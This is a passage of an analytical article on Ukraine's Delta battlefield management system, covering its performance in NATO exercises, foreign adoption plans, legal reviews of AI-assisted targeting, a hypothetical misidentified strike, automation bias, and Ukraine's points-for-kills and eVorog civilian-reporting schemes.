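Ukrainian crews had already defeated NATO troops a year earlier, at Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia, where Delta's use is documented. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*, another summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes an exercise with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. In one scenario, a force of several thousand, including a British brigade and an Estonian division, attempted a mechanised attack. A team of about ten Ukrainians mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in roughly half a day and made 30 strikes on other targets.

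Aivar Hanniotti of the Estonian Defence League led the wider opposing unit of about 100 Estonians and Ukrainians. He said the unit was able to destroy two battalions in a day and that the NATO troops "didn't even get to our drone operators". The Ukrainians used Delta to collect intelligence, identify targets and coordinate the strikes.

But another participant recalled that the attackers moved about without camouflage and set up tents and parked vehicles in the open. A competent drone crew would have found them with almost any software. The organisers also wanted to create stress and cognitive overload as quickly as possible, according to Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal, who heads the Estonian forces' drone programme. Hedgehog is good evidence that NATO units had not yet learned to hide from drones. It is weaker evidence about Delta because, as at Hohenfels, the side with Delta also had the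 more experienced drone crews.

### Should the US Army buy it?

Andreasen thinks the US Army should license Delta now. He argues that no American programme can match Delta's four years of testing in a large-scale war, and that Delta has kept working through jamming, cyberattacks and heavy losses. The Army would need its own hosting, a security review, rights over its data and connections to existing American systems. He thinks all of that can be negotiated, and that this would be quicker than building a new system.

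In the same article he says that units must test the system against "real failure", including stale tracks, duplicate reports, compromised accounts, lost cloud access, congested networks, camouflage and decoys. The need for such tests is somewhat surprising, since Ukrainian soldiers must have met all of these problems in four years of war. They probably learned to cope without anyone measuring how often the system misled them. An American brigade would get the software without the habits Ukrainian soldiers developed to cope with these problems.

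Outdated positions on the map could cause more problems for a new user than for the Ukrainians. A gun reported in the morning is more likely to still be there in the evening on a static front like Ukraine's than in a war of rapid advances. Why the front is static is disputed. According to Euromaidan Press, some US officers believe that drones dominate in Ukraine only because the front barely moves, while Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, says that drones stopped it from moving.

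Andreasen proposes better measurements than any the exercises produced: the time from detection to a correct decision, how often soldiers have to copy data by hand, how good each target's history is, and whether a unit can carry on when its links fail. The first should count only correct decisions, because a unit judged on speed alone would score well by firing at every cue.

The US Army's leaders have praised Delta but, as far as is publicly known, have not bought it. On 12 May 2026 Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it was "absolutely incredible" (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army*, 2026). He said that it connected every drone, sensor and weapon in one network, and that the American systems did not. He was probably overstating how much Delta connected, given that the artillery's Kropyva system was still not fully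 integrated in late 2024.

Driscoll responded with Operation Jailbreak, an event at Fort Carson in Colorado where engineers from the Army and its suppliers tried to make closed American systems share data. By the tenth day, he estimated that 30 to 50 companies were taking part. Military Times also reports that Army officials expect a large war in Europe to involve around 1,500 targets a day, more than people could process unaided. The Army is also building its own next-generation command system. Williams (2026) reports in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* that the defence company Anduril will lead the work to link two divisions through it. Driscoll, an influential American admirer of Delta, had resigned by September, when he praised Ukrainian innovation on a visit to Kyiv. CBS News covered the visit in *Former Army Secretary Driscoll praises Ukraine's warfare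 innovation in Kyiv*.

### Germany, Norway and a waiting list

Delta's good results at CWIX do not commit NATO to adopting it. In January 2025 a spokeswoman for Allied Command Transformation told Rozouvan that the alliance had not adopted Delta, though it "could potentially be used" to plan joint operations.

Individual members have moved faster. In October 2026 the German army tried Delta in a drone exercise with Ukrainian instructors and several European partners, defence minister Boris Pistorius said the following month (Safronov, 2026, *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*). He did not give results, but the German government was evidently pleased with the trial. On 23 November he and his Ukrainian counterpart, Evgeniy Khmara, signed a letter of intent in Berlin. Khmara signed another with Norway in Oslo the next day (Σταύρου, 2026, *DELTA*).

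Under an initiative called DELTA Lab, Ukraine and Germany will both be able to use Delta, adapt it to their own forces and help develop it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026) states that Germany will not receive Ukrainian combat data or any other operational data. Germany will therefore start with an empty map, which its own drones, radars and soldiers will have to fill, and its analysts will have to learn which reports to trust. A separate agreement must still settle the practical, technical and legal terms before Germany gets access to Delta.

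Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the Centre of Innovations, had described a similar plan a few days earlier under the name Delta for Partners. He told Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, that several countries were waiting and that the first would get Delta in 2027, but he would not name them. The Centre wants to share the source code within a closed community of countries, send them each new feature and accept theirs in return. Ukrainian companies are to get access first, by the end of 2026, followed by several months of testing, including security tests.

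A partner with the source code can look for hidden flaws itself instead of relying on Ukraine's assurances. But a leak of the code from any member country could help Russian hackers find flaws in software that Ukraine is using in the war. Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users to test Delta for a while before they rely on it in operations.

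## Who is responsible when AI helps to find a target?

The law of armed conflict applies the same rules to an attack whether or not software helped to find the target. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that binds Ukraine. Under Article 48, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a headquarters with a day to plan must do more than a crew under fire.

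Articles 51 and 57 also prohibit attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Whether an attack breaks this rule depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. Civilian deaths therefore do not by themselves make an attack unlawful, and it can be unlawful even if, by luck, no civilians die.

Geneva Call trains soldiers in international humanitarian law. Its guide for Ukrainian drone units, *Guidelines & Key Issues in Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2026), states that operators can be prosecuted for unlawful attacks they carry out. Commanders can be prosecuted for unlawful orders they give or approve, and for doing nothing about violations they knew of or should have known of. Ukraine as a state is responsible for all these violations. But war crimes generally require more than carelessness, so a careless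 strike can put the state in breach of the law without making anyone criminally liable.

Ukraine's planned civilian AI law will add little to this. *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026) explains that the law will resemble the European Union's AI Act but leave out defence, because the government thinks restrictions would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* reports that the armed forces have approved a concept for using AI and formed units to test it at the front, but describes no limits on use. In a submission to the UN, Ukraine lists the international declarations on military AI that it has endorsed, but these are political commitments. Geneva Call's guide is more practical, though it only makes recommendations.

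### Does Delta need a legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty clearly covers a missile, but it is less clear whether it covers a decision-support system, which informs a human decision to use force but does not itself select and attack a target.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that military AI software often needs a legal review as a means of warfare. He defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. In his view, this includes software that helps people identify targets, even if people make the final decision, but not software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. His main examples are Israeli systems used in Gaza. By his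 definition, Delta's target detection software, Avengers, would also need a review, and so, probably, would Target Hub, which turns objects on the map into tasks. Delta's flight scheduling is harder to classify.

Other lawyers are less certain. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants reviews of AI that is built into weapons or influences how soldiers use them, but that states have not settled whether such AI needs review. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might buy Delta without a review unless its lawyers decided that the software was an integral part of a weapon.

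In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja warn against arguing too narrowly over these labels. They would ask what the software does and whether the law regulates that function. This approach seems more useful because a reviewer would then have to ask for Avengers' false-alarm rate, which the ministry has not published. The public might never learn that rate. Buchan notes that states usually keep their reviews secret and that fewer than 20 are known to conduct them.

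Buchan thinks an existing system also needs a new review after a material change to its software. Retraining Avengers on snowy footage would probably not count, but extending it from vehicles to people might, since a detector can recognise a soldier without recognising that he is trying to surrender. If a developer puts a model trained on Avengers Labs into a drone that chooses its own targets, the model becomes part of a weapon and the drone clearly needs a review.

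### A grain auger becomes a howitzer

In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance drone films a grain auger at 08:00. The auger, a long steel tube on two wheels that farmers use to fill silos, is half hidden under trees beside a farmyard, and from above it resembles a towed howitzer. Avengers flags the object, and a reviewer labels it an enemy howitzer and publishes the record. An analyst at another headquarters copies the record into a second layer without linking the two. A neighbouring unit then mentions the gun in a chat message, which someone enters as a third record at 10:30. At noon a commander sees three reports of a howitzer and orders a strike. An attack drone hits the auger and kills the farmer repairing it.

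The developers could have put more farm machinery in the training images, told users how often the software confuses it with artillery, and designed the map to warn users when several records came from the same video. But they did not plan or decide on this attack, so it would be hard to hold any one of them criminally responsible, and the ministry is mostly responsible for their mistakes.

The reviewer had the best chance to stop the error. The picture supported the label "unknown object", and the crew was still overhead and could have looked for ammunition, wheel tracks or soldiers. The analyst could have opened the original image and searched for older ones. If the auger had stood in the same yard before the war reached the village, it was unlikely to be a gun. Copying the record made things worse by hiding that both entries came from one sighting.

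The commander had the clearest legal duty to verify the target and to consider who might be in the farmyard. The commander could have opened the three records and seen that the only sighting was four hours old. Asking for another look was probably feasible, especially since nobody had seen the supposed howitzer fire. A superior who had delegated the authority to strike still had to supervise how the commander used it.

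The strike crew was the last to see the auger and had the closest view. Under Geneva Call's checklist, crews should identify the target again in real time and break off the attack if they have any doubt. The pilot might have noticed the farmer, but the order, map and coordinates had all led the pilot to expect a howitzer, and there may have been only a few seconds of poor video. Software that keeps a drone on its target would have guided it to the auger.

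Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem", in which many people's decisions at different stages shape the outcome, making it hard to say who is to blame. In this case the commander carries most of the legal duty, although the reviewer had more time to examine the picture. Investigators who looked only at the final order would miss the review stage, where the mistake was easiest to correct.

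Geneva Call recommends confirming a target through at least two independent sources where feasible. The earlier hypothetical example shows why independence matters. Avengers found 70% of real military vehicles and wrongly flagged 2% of everything else, and 14 of its 34 cues were right. Suppose a second, independent source with the same error rates examines those 34 objects. It would confirm about 10 of the 14 real vehicles and, on average, fewer than one of the 20 false ones. An object that both sources flagged would be a real vehicle about 96% of the time. If the second report were a copy of the first, the chance would still be 41%. If the second report came from running Avengers on another video of the auger, the chance would be somewhere in between, since the same shape could cause the same error twice.

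### Does a human really decide?

The Ukrainian armed forces' press office says that AI is not integrated into command and decision-making, and that only military personnel make decisions based on AI analysis (dev.ua, *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained where AI is already being used*). Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI research centre, told Reuters in June 2026 that AI already helps to plan combat operations (Kiprinform, *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the software makes suggestions and people decide whether to follow them, but then it matters how freely people can decide.

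People tend to trust automated systems more than their own judgement. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this automation bias, together with time pressure, can lead operators to approve recommendations passively. At worst, they argue, a decision-support system then works as an autonomous weapon in practice. They compare types of system and do not measure how Delta's reviewers behave. Their example of a system built for rapid approval is Gospel, which Israel has reportedly used to recommend targets in Gaza. Ukraine's own UN submission lists excessive reliance on AI among the main risks.

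Delta's reviewers may also be short of time, if small groups of analysts do face thousands of flagged targets a day. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Some haste in Ukraine is unavoidable, because a real howitzer may move within minutes. But an army that connects more video feeds than its analysts can check has created part of the time shortage.

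There is also a good case that these tools help people choose targets more carefully. Someone who has watched thirty feeds since dawn will miss things, and a cue can direct attention to a vehicle that nobody had noticed. Delta's object records give a commander more to check than coordinates read over the radio. According to Geneva Call, the system also includes a map of cultural heritage sites, so planners can see a protected church before they choose a target near it. Avengers is less helpful for sparing civilians because it mainly looks for military equipment, so it would flag the auger but probably not the farmer.

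The share of cues that reviewers reject would be a useful test of human control. In the example with 34 cues, a careful reviewer would reject about 20, or nearly 60%. If reviewers rejected only 5%, they would be approving most of the mistakes. The ministry could also add known false cues to the queue and count how many reviewers approve, which would be better evidence of human control than another assurance that a person is involved.

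### What the records can prove

Since Delta reportedly never deletes data, an investigator could in principle reconstruct the auger strike years later. The records should show who first wrote "howitzer", which picture they had, when the copies appeared and how old the sighting was at the time of the attack. They might not show whether the commander opened the picture. Andreasen's article for the Modern War Institute mentions "auditability" among Delta's security features but does not explain which actions the system logs. His list of what an object record can hold does not include an estimate of civilian harm. Geneva Call recommends that units write down that estimate and their legal reasons for the attack. Without those notes, an investigator would have to rely on people's memories.

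Strike videos provide a second set of evidence. According to Averre, troops upload them to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, the state defence-technology programme, check them. Harald Mundt of Geneva Call says in Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* that a drone's whole approach is recorded on video and goes into a central database, which he doesn't name. He says this makes it easier to hold pilots accountable.

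Brave1's check confirms that a drone hit its target, but not that the attack was lawful. In the auger case, the video would show a drone striking what its pilot aimed at. A specialist might recognise the farm machinery and refuse to count the hit, but the video wouldn't show what the commander knew at noon or whether anyone had looked for civilians. It would be much better evidence of an obvious crime, such as an attack on a soldier with his hands up.

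The archive may also be incomplete. Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, US Army lawyers who largely defend the Ukrainian system, note in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that it was unclear whether units had to submit all their footage. A unit could withhold footage of a questionable strike. The ministry's totals of verified hits therefore don't show how often Ukrainian drones hit the wrong target.

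### Points for hits

Units have a strong reason to submit their successes, because verified hits earn points that they can spend on equipment in Brave1's online marketplace. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), by Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel and law professor, gives some of the values:

| Result or purchase | Points |
|---|---:|
| Enemy soldier wounded | 8 |
| Enemy soldier killed | 12 |
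| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |
| Price of a basic attack drone | 1.3 |
| Price of a heavy "Vampire" drone | 43 |

Officials adjust the point values as priorities change. They doubled the reward for killing an infantryman from six to 12, and Mykhailo Fedorov credited the change with a dramatic rise in Russian casualties, according to DroneXL (2025).

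Ukraine defends the scheme mainly on practical grounds, arguing that it sends equipment to the units that use it best, avoids slow procurement and gives the military verified data, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills* reports. Alcala thinks the scheme is lawful, since it rewards attacks that the law already permits and doesn't deny enemy soldiers their protections. The points also go to units, not individuals. Bird and Lukomski add that the need for video encourages soldiers to attack clear military targets.

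Critics worry about how the rewards affect soldiers. Alcala quotes a Ukrainian prosecutor who wants them to return "as human beings, not as killing machines". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one entry in which a surveillance drone zooms in on the face of an apparently dead Russian. Alcala's concern that rewards could influence how soldiers interpret an ambiguous situation bears most directly on targeting. Fedorov himself claims that doubling the points for infantry led to more infantry casualties. If so, the points change what crews choose to attack, which lends Alcala's concern some support.

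Bird and Lukomski accept that a unit trying to earn points might strike on weak intelligence, but they expect the shortage of munitions to discourage it. This is not very convincing at the prices Alcala gives, because one kill earns enough for nine basic drones. A unit could waste eight on doubtful targets and still break even if the ninth killed a soldier. Crews also risk giving away their position whenever they fly, which may restrain them more than the price of drones does.

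The difference in points between wounding and killing is more troubling. A unit gets four more points if the soldier dies, but Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacking anyone left defenceless by wounds. The specialists who check the videos should be most careful when they see a second strike on the same person. The scheme can also reward restraint. A capture earns ten times as many points as a kill, and evacuating wounded comrades now earns more than killing enemies, according to War on the Rocks.

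### Civilians who report through eVorog

Civilians who report Russian troops through the eVorog chatbot can help start an attack, because officials pass validated reports to Delta. Article 51 of the Protocol protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but does not define direct participation.

ICRC guidance from 2009 sets three conditions for a civilian's act to count as direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy; it must cause that harm directly; and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. In *The Erosion of Distinction* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Alberto Fernández Moreno, a Spanish army officer, argues that reporting enemy positions through eVorog clearly meets all three, because the message feeds a targeting system and can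 lead to a strike. DeGroote, in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine* (2025), thinks such reporting meets them only in exceptional cases. Mačák, writing as an ICRC legal adviser in *Will the centre hold?* (2023), also says that digital help qualifies only in narrow circumstances.

They differ mainly over causation, and DeGroote's view fits most reports better. If a woman writes that tanks passed her house an hour ago, someone still has to validate the message, a drone has to find the tanks, and a commander has to order an attack. A man who sends the exact position of a parked rocket launcher while a crew waits to fire is much closer to a military spotter. Delta makes the second case more likely by shortening the time between a report and a strike, and the sender may not know which case applies.

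A civilian who does take a direct part in the fighting remains a civilian but loses protection from attack while doing so. Russian soldiers could then lawfully fire at that person, though they would still have to avoid excessive harm to civilians nearby. If the Russians capture an informant, they may prosecute that person but must not kill or mistreat them. Unlike a captured soldier, a civilian has no immunity from trial for taking part in the fighting.

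A soldier can rarely tell whether someone with a phone is reporting his position or calling a relative. DeGroote recalls that Ukraine's first war crimes trial of the full-scale invasion convicted a Russian soldier who had shot a civilian he suspected of giving away his position. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), published by the Dutch research centre HCSS, cites a Russian defector who said that his unit in Bucha had permission to shoot anyone with a phone. HCSS acknowledges that the Russian authorities may have planted the story to explain the killings there. Such an order would be unlawful, because merely holding a phone is not direct participation in hostilities.

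DeGroote argues that Ukraine should have warned eVorog's users about these risks, and suspects it gave no warning because one would discourage people from using the chatbot. He also objects to placing the chatbot in Diia, the app Ukrainians use to pay taxes and renew passports, since a Russian attack on the military function could disable the civilian ones. Article 58 requires states to keep the two apart as far as feasible. DeGroote thinks this was feasible, and points out that Ukraine's app for reporting incoming missiles is separate from Diia. A warning might reduce the number of useful reports the army receives, but people in occupied areas should know before they send a report that Russian soldiers may treat them as targets.
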